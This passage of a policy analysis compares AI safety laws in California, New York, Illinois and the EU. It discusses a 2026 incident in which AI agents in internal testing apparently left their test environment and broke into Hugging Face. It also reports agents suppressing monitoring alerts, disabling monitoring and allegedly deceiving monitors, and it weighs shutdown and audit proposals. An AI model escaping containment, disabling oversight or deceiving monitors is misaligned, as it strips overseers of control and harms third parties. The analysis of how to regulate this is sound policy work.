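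This is also a tripwire, but its condition is something the model does, not an ability it has. That could make it more reliable, because a capability threshold fails when a company underestimates its model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But OpenAI still uses capability to decide where to monitor, since the requirement covers training and evaluations with tools only for models at least as capable as Sol.

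Whether OpenAI could apply its framework was also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied.

Critics argued that OpenAI should have applied the Critical rule earlier. After the July break-in, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune (2026) that the model involved "looks awfully like" one that met the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI would have the required safeguards in place before continuing. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, agreed that this was the plain reading. OpenAI implicitly rejected that reading by saying that Astra had played no part in the break-in and later calling Astra its first Critical model.

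### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53's main duties took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but was treating it as High as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had launched under that classification.

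OpenAI's framework requires some models with High cyber abilities to have safeguards meant to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when High cyber abilities occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model.

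The reading makes some sense, because a model that can find security flaws but cannot act for long without supervision has less opportunity to go wrong on its own. But it helps OpenAI only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the system card says the model can "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That does not prove the model had such autonomy, since a user may supervise it during a long task. The case therefore depends on a second capability judgment, which OpenAI also made itself.

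OpenAI explained the ambiguous clause in a report on the model whose release depended on it. If the explanation changed the clause's meaning, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI should have published a revised framework with a justification. OpenAI had no further duty if it was only restating what the clause had always meant. SB 53 provides no test for telling a clarification from a modification.

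California's Attorney General, who alone can enforce the act's penalties, seems not to have responded publicly to the complaint. A case would be difficult because a court might hesitate to penalize a company for following a plausible reading of its own ambiguous text. Even if the state won, the penalty for one violation could not exceed $1 million.

### Does enforcement lead companies to promise less?

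The complaint supports the view that the law has given the promises some force. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. Now a small watchdog group can accuse it of breaking the law, and the company has to defend its reading of a specific clause. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition intensified.

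Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its general promise to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented the change or required a justification, because the Responsible Scaling Policy was no longer the document the law enforced. In the same December post, Anthropic had announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described the older policy as voluntary.

OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's complaint. The top cyber tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework* matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level almost word for word, but the legal document omits the instruction to halt development at that level. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk but may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. The document also omits the special safeguards at issue in the complaint, so a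 similar complaint today would have much less text to rely on.

Other passages are equally hard to violate. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, and adopts safeguards "as appropriate". Lawyers probably worded these passages cautiously because they expect a regulator to read them. The wording is the clearest evidence that requiring companies to follow their frameworks encourages them to promise less, at least in the document that binds them.

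The voluntary documents are weaker evidence for that view. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI blamed legal enforcement for its changes. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to drop the pause reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. OpenAI added its clause about rivals five months before Newsom signed SB 53.

Anthropic had already loosened smaller promises. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated stronger protections against biological weapons, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that harm was much more likely to come from misuse by many users than from theft by an employee.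 Both explanations are reasonable, but in each case the company relaxed a requirement when it had become difficult to meet or was about to apply.

Competition and practical difficulty therefore seem to have weakened the voluntary promises more than the law did. The law has mainly separated the voluntary promises from the legally required ones. The separation is incomplete because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could not legally claim to be following its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it, but it could openly stop following it.

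OpenAI and Anthropic both now argue that voluntary promises are not enough. OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. No state law yet takes that decision away from the developer.

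## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and California's return to audits and shutdown rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the incident. By late November, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, and Newsom was promoting audits and shutdown rules that in some respects went further than the bill he had vetoed.

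### Why SB 53 did not require a report

State officials concluded that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. To meet the threshold, an event has to fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the law defines.

The act counts tampering with a frontier model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a frontier model only if it leads to a death or an injury. Hugging Face stores models for many developers, but it found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incident fits the description of loss of control well, but there were no reports of anyone being hurt. It also fell far short of the casualties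 or the $1 billion of damage that count as a catastrophe under the act.

That leaves deception of the developer, the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Falsifying a log would be deception, but getting through a technical barrier is not clearly so. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and access to five datasets is weak evidence that a model could do $1 billion of damage.

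The state's conclusion therefore seems right unless the agents deceived OpenAI. The attorney general later alleged that OpenAI's models in general "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If the models did so in July, OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why it owed no report.

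A later episode fits the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents interfered with OpenAI's own oversight, and they did so outside a test. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

### What the European and New York rules would have required

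The EU's Code of Practice probably required OpenAI to report the incident. It gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it hurts anyone, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. But the AI Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on the market may have removed that duty, and the Commission could not fine anyone for a missed report until 2 August.

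New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition, so it would not have required a report even if it had already been in force. The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 probably would have required one, because it covered failures of a model's controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Without Hochul's rewrite, that version would have been in force by July, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the state. SB 1047 had defined safety incidents in nearly the same way.

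Legislators in both states had therefore already written definitions that fit this kind of event, two years before it happened in California's case.

### OpenAI's amendment and Wiener's objection

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity at every stage of development.

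OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This covers the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, and it drops the requirement that someone be hurt. But it leaves out events that a regulator would presumably want to know about, such as a model escaping from its test environment without breaking into another company, a thief stealing a model's weights, or a model switching off its developer's monitoring, as the agents OpenAI described in October did.

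The extension to training and evaluation matters less than it appears to, because SB 53 already applies to companies that have only begun to train a frontier model, and its definition of an incident is not limited to released models. The injury requirement was the larger obstacle to reporting the July break-in. Deleting that requirement from the clause on loss of control would have made the break-in reportable without a new category.

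OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation, but its later paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers and to support independent assessments. According to the paper, the models involved in the break-in were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full cyber abilities. A law that applies only at release would not cover this danger, because a model can be at its least restricted while its developer is testing it.

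Wiener, by contrast, thought Newsom had made a mistake in 2024 by vetoing SB 1047, Pho reported. The record supports him on incident reporting, but it is less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on unsafe use had an exception for "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI could have argued that a test of hacking ability qualified. The state could have replied that a test without proper monitoring was not reasonable, but it would also have had to show an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

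SB 1047 would also have required OpenAI to have a way to shut the models down before it started training them. The attorney general says that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, so there was time to use an off switch. But OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI would have had to know something was wrong before it shut the model down, so a shutdown rule would have needed a monitoring rule alongside it.

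### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

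Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

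He also accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the company handed over little beyond "self-serving blog posts", other material that was already public, and some redacted messages that described selected incidents in general terms. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

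OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. Other companies did disclose similar escapes, which supports his claim that the problem is shared but does not explain why more than 50 of OpenAI's incidents had stayed private.

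The suit relies on two older and broader parts of California law, Xinhua reported. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Neither requires the state to prove a catastrophic risk, which may be why Bonta chose them. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but coverage of the suit focuses on safeguards and misleading claims.

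The older laws also let Bonta seek a court order, which SB 53 does not provide for. He wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, the judge may have to decide what safeguards are adequate for an internal test. That would in effect set a substantive standard for one company after the fact, although no legislator has voted for such a standard.

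The fines are small by comparison. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Penalties under the older law could total much more if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases.

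Bonta will probably find it hard to prove that OpenAI is a public nuisance, because his complaint is mostly about future harm to critical infrastructure and institutions, and the known damage from July is far more limited. SB 1047 would have let him argue directly that the risk was unreasonable.

### Two laws that certify auditors but require no audits

In September, before the lawsuit, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up state certification of "independent verification organizations" with enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend improvements. Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

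Using a certified verifier under SB 813 is voluntary. A frontier developer that hires one can publish the result and perhaps win some public trust. The law fills a gap in SB 53 only for developers that choose to use a verifier, and they may well be the ones that need checking least.

Certification could still become important later. A legislature that wants to require audits needs to know who is qualified to do them, and California will soon have a list of such auditors. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028 but has no comparable system for certifying auditors. Developers subject to the Illinois law might well choose auditors that California has approved.

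### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September, Newsom signed an order that sped up both new laws and asked for advice on stronger ones. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements for verification organizations, and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work under the second law. It also told the agency to report by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effect of four changes to state law:

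- requiring every large frontier developer to have verifiers on site, carrying out regular audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with verifiers checking continually that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

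The last item refers to "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". The order's introduction mentions agents that had worked undetected for months to hack other companies, as well as apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. It says these revelations had led many Americans, and some company leaders, to call for slower development and stricter rules.

The order placed no new duty on developers. A governor can direct state agencies, but only the legislature could turn the four ideas into law. Kuang (2026) nevertheless reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The shutdown requirement is the clearest example. Embedded verifiers would go well beyond the bill's yearly audit, since they could watch tests as they happened.

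Under the second item, verifiers would have checked developers' documents against standards that a verification organization itself judged adequate. A developer could have chosen a verifier with easy standards, much as it can now write itself an easy framework. The report that followed assigned the job of judging the standards to the state.

### What the November report recommends

Newsom's office released the recommendations on 18 November, two days after the deadline. Four outside experts advised on them: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The office says the state, not the companies, should set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent verifiers would test models throughout training, development and deployment.

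Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, lists the proposals in more detail. The table compares the main ones with the two earlier bills.

| Matter | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | None beyond the developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
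| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | None required | Testing and verification at every stage |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | Not applicable | Possibly the state |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement | Developer must show it can; state can order it in an emergency |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, and former employees too |
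| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | State can limit it; developers disclose the compute they use for it |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Not among the announced proposals |

Letting the state assign auditors would address a problem that SB 1047 did not. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace it the next year. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs in order to keep working with them. The report also suggests that the state license auditors and revoke the license of any auditor that loses its independence or expertise. A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

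The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, has no precedent in either bill. The governor's office describes a power to cap the development and use of such systems. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These figures would help the state see whether that automation is speeding up, though a company might struggle to separate automated research from ordinary work its staff do with AI tools.

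The report describes two shutdown rules. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can turn their models off, a requirement similar to SB 1047's. The state could also order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for such an order.

If a company refuses to obey a shutdown order, the state needs a way to enforce it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined the most obvious way, cutting the electricity, and found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. Officials would first have to find the machines, and cutting grid power might not stop them. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues argue that going through the courts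 is more realistic. They also criticize earlier proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and saying too little about how to do it. Their paper came out three weeks before the California report, but the same criticism applies to the report.

California's own proposal partly avoids this problem by requiring companies to prepare for a shutdown and having verifiers check the preparations. If a company's staff can stop a model in minutes, the state needs a penalty severe enough to make them do it, not access to the power supply. As under SB 1047, the requirement could not reach copies that others had already downloaded.

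The report's baseline standards would apply to every AI company, so they would require more of small developers than either earlier bill did. This addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but his other objection, about holding back innovation, could still apply. That will depend largely on how much the standards require of companies such as a start-up whose product schedules dental appointments.

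### Was it the incident that changed the politics?

California's politicians may have changed their minds because of the break-in, rather than because anyone had found a better design for the rules. Most of the ideas were already available. SB 1047 had included audits and shutdown requirements in 2024. In March 2025, Newsom's first expert group recommended third-party evaluation of models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). That summer, a California State Assembly committee amended SB 53 to make developers disclose whether they could shut down their models in a critical incident, but the signed law does not contain that requirement.

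The new proposals also support this reading, because they are stricter than the earlier bill in several areas, including the reporting deadline, the independence of auditors and the state's power to order a shutdown. If a more acceptable design had won Newsom over, they should have required less of companies than the bill he rejected. Officials elsewhere also acted in the same few weeks. Hochul raised the idea of a kill switch in September, and Senate negotiators drafted a federal power to block unsafe models.

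But the timing makes the incident a much more likely cause of the shutdown and incident-reporting rules than of the audit rules. The Illinois legislature had passed mandatory audits in May 2026, with OpenAI's support, two months before the break-in. SB 813 and AB 1405 were also introduced in early 2025. The incident may have persuaded Newsom to sign them or to implement them faster, but support for outside checks was already growing.

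Newsom had other reasons to act. He leaves office in January and is widely expected to run for president, according to CalMatters. He presented the recommendations in Washington and contrasted them with Trump's reliance on voluntary agreements. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to adopt California's approach or treat it as a minimum. It is easier for him to recommend a strict bill because he will not have to negotiate it, sign it or answer to the companies it covers. The bills he signed in September did not require audits.

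His change of position is consistent with his 2024 veto message, in which he asked for evidence before the state regulated. By September 2026 he could cite real attacks. SB 53 was supposed to supply such evidence, as Ziosi and her co-authors point out. But the evidence that prompted the executive order came mainly from companies' voluntary disclosures, and the attorney general's investigation revealed the larger count of OpenAI's incidents. If the definition of reportable incidents had been wider, officials might have learned of some of the earlier escapes in time to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

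The decision now passes to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, another Democrat. He has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Those are the two proposals most closely connected with the summer's break-ins. He did not mention state safety standards or compulsory audits in his statement, though these would also constrain developers in years without such incidents. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation, so audits may have some industry support.

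## Do these laws show that conditional limits are the ones that can pass?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all included safety frameworks in their rules, but most of the stronger duties were dropped before any developer had to comply with them. The table compares the six main texts.

| Text | Disclosure duty | Adherence duty | Substantive standard | Release prohibition | Shutdown capability |
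|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes | Yes | Reasonable care | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Appropriate safeguards | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois act (signed in 2026) | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Mostly to the AI Office | Yes, for signatories | Minimum security, plus the AI Act's general duty to mitigate risks | Yes, but the provider sets the acceptable risk | No, though a provider may have to withdraw or recall a model |

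### One dangerous model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company had revenue of $800 million last year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is twice the compute threshold in the three state laws and twenty times the EU's. The company's revenue also makes it a large developer in all three states. The company plans to release the model in March 2028, when all of these rules will apply. In February, its tests show that the model has crossed the company's own threshold for biological weapons. In its framework, the company promised not to release such a model until filters block nearly all requests for help with pathogens, and the filters are not ready.

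In California, the company does not have to tell anyone about the test result yet, because crossing a threshold is not a critical safety incident. If it has assessed the risks of using the model internally, it must send the state a summary, but it can choose any reasonable schedule for doing so. The public may not learn of the result until the day of release, since the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer publish its risk summaries "concurrently with" deployment. If the company releases the model without the filters, it breaks its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or 0.125% of the company's revenue. The company could also withdraw the promise before the release and justify the change within 30 days.

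New York's rules lead to almost the same result. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the company must summarize its internal risks every three months unless DIGIT, a new state office, agrees to a different schedule. So DIGIT might hear about the model a little sooner than California would. But if the company has filed its disclosure statement and paid its fee, DIGIT cannot forbid the release.

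Illinois adds a yearly audit. The auditor would presumably report that the company had broken its promise, but the report could come many months after the release. The state also requires machine-readable risk summaries, which should help outsiders compare models but don't affect whether the company can release one. If each state treated the release as a single first violation, the company would owe at most $3 million in total, or 0.375% of its revenue.

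Only the EU's rules require the company to stop the release. If it has signed the Code and uses the same threshold as a risk tier, the risk is unacceptable under its framework without the filters. It must hold the model back, add the safeguards and repeat the assessment. By the time the model goes on sale, it must also give the AI Office its reasons for finding the risk acceptable. The company could still decide that a weaker filter was good enough, and that decision would stand unless the Commission challenged it. A company that had not signed would have only the AI Act's general duty to mitigate systemic risks. The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, or $24 million for this company, which is eight times the combined maximum in the three states.

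In the United States, only the company has a clear power under these laws to stop the release. California's attorney general might ask a court for an order under the state's Unfair Competition Law, as he has in his suit against OpenAI, because SB 53 does not limit the remedies available under other laws. In the EU, the Commission could restrict or withdraw the model once it was on the market, but its power to act earlier is uncertain.

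Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could have acted more directly, by going to court before the release and arguing that the missing filters made the risk unreasonable. If 10^18 operations cost one dollar, the training run cost $200 million, so both bills would have covered the model.

The federal government has already restricted two models without a frontier AI statute. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A directive like this could limit who used a model, but it would not keep the model from American customers.

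### What legislatures passed and governors removed

The view that conditional limits are the politically viable kind combines three claims, each stronger than the last: that a legislature can enact conditional frameworks, that conditional limits pass more easily than bans, and that no other kind of limit can pass.

Three states have enacted framework laws, Illinois almost unanimously, so such laws can pass. But the statutes themselves don't limit what a model may do, and they leave each company to decide both the "if" and the "then".

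The table also makes the idea look more widely tested than it is. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. CSIS argues that the American and European rules developed together, through many of the same companies, campaign groups and experts. Besides Yoshua Bengio, the experts included Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both the EU's Code and California's expert report. One idea seems to have spread to four places, rather than each place discovering independently that it works.

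It is less clear whether conditional limits pass more easily than bans. The release prohibitions in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were conditional, since they barred a release only if it posed an unreasonable risk. Both legislatures passed the bills comfortably, with a 58 to 1 vote in the New York Senate, but neither prohibition became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul negotiated the prohibition out of the RAISE Act.

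The laws that the same two governors signed are also conditional. They differ from the earlier bills mainly in who decides whether the condition has been met. Under the earlier bills, an attorney general could have disputed the developer's judgment about the risk and asked a court to settle it. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the state can dispute only whether the developer kept its commitments. The EU's Code falls between these two approaches.

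After comparing nine American, European and voluntary frameworks, CSIS concluded that the most demanding state bills had failed to gain traction, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. The conclusion is right about the outcomes but understates how far the demanding bills got. Two legislatures voted for a release prohibition, and in each state the governor stopped it. Two governors' decisions are weak evidence for a general rule about what is politically possible.

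### The missing vote on a ban

Comparing conditional limits with bans would require votes on bans, but US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and the European Parliament seem to have held no floor votes in 2025 or 2026 on prohibiting superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) or pausing frontier development. The period's best-known vote on an AI "moratorium" concerned a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI, rather than to AI development. The US Senate removed that proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 (Alvarez, 2025).

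The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could test whether an outright ban can pass. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, announced it on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the bill on 23 September. It did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that its chances looked poor because the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

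The bill would:

- permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity
- ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has issued safety rules
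- require developers to submit plans before they build an advanced system and to get federal approval before they deploy it.

People who broke these rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls a "corporate death penalty".

Despite its name, the bill is partly conditional. The pause would end when the rules are ready, and a developer could deploy an advanced system if the department approved it. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which is close to a tripwire. Even the permanent prohibition would apply only to systems that reach a certain level of ability.

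The Sanders bill differs from SB 53 mainly in its default. SB 53 lets a developer proceed unless its own framework forbids it, while the Sanders bill would make the developer wait until a federal agency was satisfied. The company in the earlier example would face much worse than a fine for missing filters. Its model can help with biological weapons, so the model probably has one of the banned characteristics, and filters would not remove that ability.

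Two milder bills allow a rough comparison. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. On the day Sanders announced his ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams describes it as a bill for voluntary federal standards on the use of AI agents.

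Both of these bills had a Republican sponsor from the start, while an independent and a Democrat proposed the ban. This is modest evidence that conditional or voluntary rules attract broader support. But a legislator risks little by sponsoring a bill, and none of the three appears to have become law.

The evidence does not support the strongest claim, that only conditional limits can pass. If Congress has never voted on a ban on superintelligence, the absence of one does not show that it could not pass. The EU has also passed a narrow unconditional ban. Its AI Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and a developer cannot make such a system lawful by writing a framework for it. No leading developer depends on selling these systems, but the ban shows that legislators are willing to prohibit a kind of AI system outright when hardly anyone would defend it.

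### Why the weaker duties survived

So far, cost explains these outcomes better than conditionality does. SB 53 is conditional and fairly cheap for the companies it covers, and it passed. The release prohibitions were also conditional, but they could have blocked a major product launch, and neither survived. The EU's ban on abuse-generating systems is unconditional but costs the leading developers little, and it passed. The Sanders bill, which is unconditional and would be expensive for them, has not had a vote.

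The shutdown requirement fits this explanation less well. Developers can presumably already switch off models on their own servers, so the duty should be easy to meet, at least for companies that do not publish their models' weights. Yet a CSIS analysis running to June 2026 found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept it. Newsom and others revived the idea only after the summer's break-ins.

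Another explanation is that legislators wrote into law what companies were already doing. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough. New York's amendment repeats the passage almost word for word.

This account is true of frameworks but not of the Seoul promise to hold back models that were too dangerous. SB 1047 would have let a court enforce a similar restriction, and several companies that had made the promise opposed the bill. Legislators therefore wrote into law only the part of existing practice that left the final judgment with the company.

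Existing practice was also less consistent than the findings suggest. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Only three of the seven companies graded in the index reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. A duty to publish and follow a serious framework might require the other four to change their practices.

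The Illinois audit requirement goes beyond what developers already do, and it is not the least burdensome option. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. The requirement passed with the support of two leading developers, so a new burden does not always prevent a bill from passing. But an auditor who finds a violation cannot delay a launch, so the audit is much less threatening to developers than a prohibition on release.

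Lobbying shaped the details. For example, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes in New York both to pressure from the technology industry and to the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

Lobbying in Illinois changed the bill's strongest clause, the audit requirement, but did not remove it. After hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, legislators clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how it would protect company secrets. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

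The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of cost, because companies fight hardest against the rules that would cost them most. Lobbying also does not explain why two legislatures passed release prohibitions over the industry's objections. Industry pressure on that clause seems to have swayed governors rather than legislators. A governor who hopes to run for president, or who worries about companies leaving the state, may be easier to persuade than a legislature where sponsors need only a majority.

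Federal pressure explains less. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Trump won his second term, and Illinois passed the most demanding of the three state laws after Trump's executive order. But it may have had some effect in New York. In November 2025, according to Alvarez, House Republican leaders were considering a new attempt to preempt state AI laws. Hochul reached her agreement with legislators the next month and praised the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". A text shared with California may have looked easier to defend in Washington than one only New York had adopted.

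The European Parliament never had to vote on the duty not to proceed, because the AI Act left that duty to the Code, which experts wrote after the Act had passed. Such a vote might well have failed. CSIS reports that the member states' negotiators were reluctant to place any obligations on frontier developers, and experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

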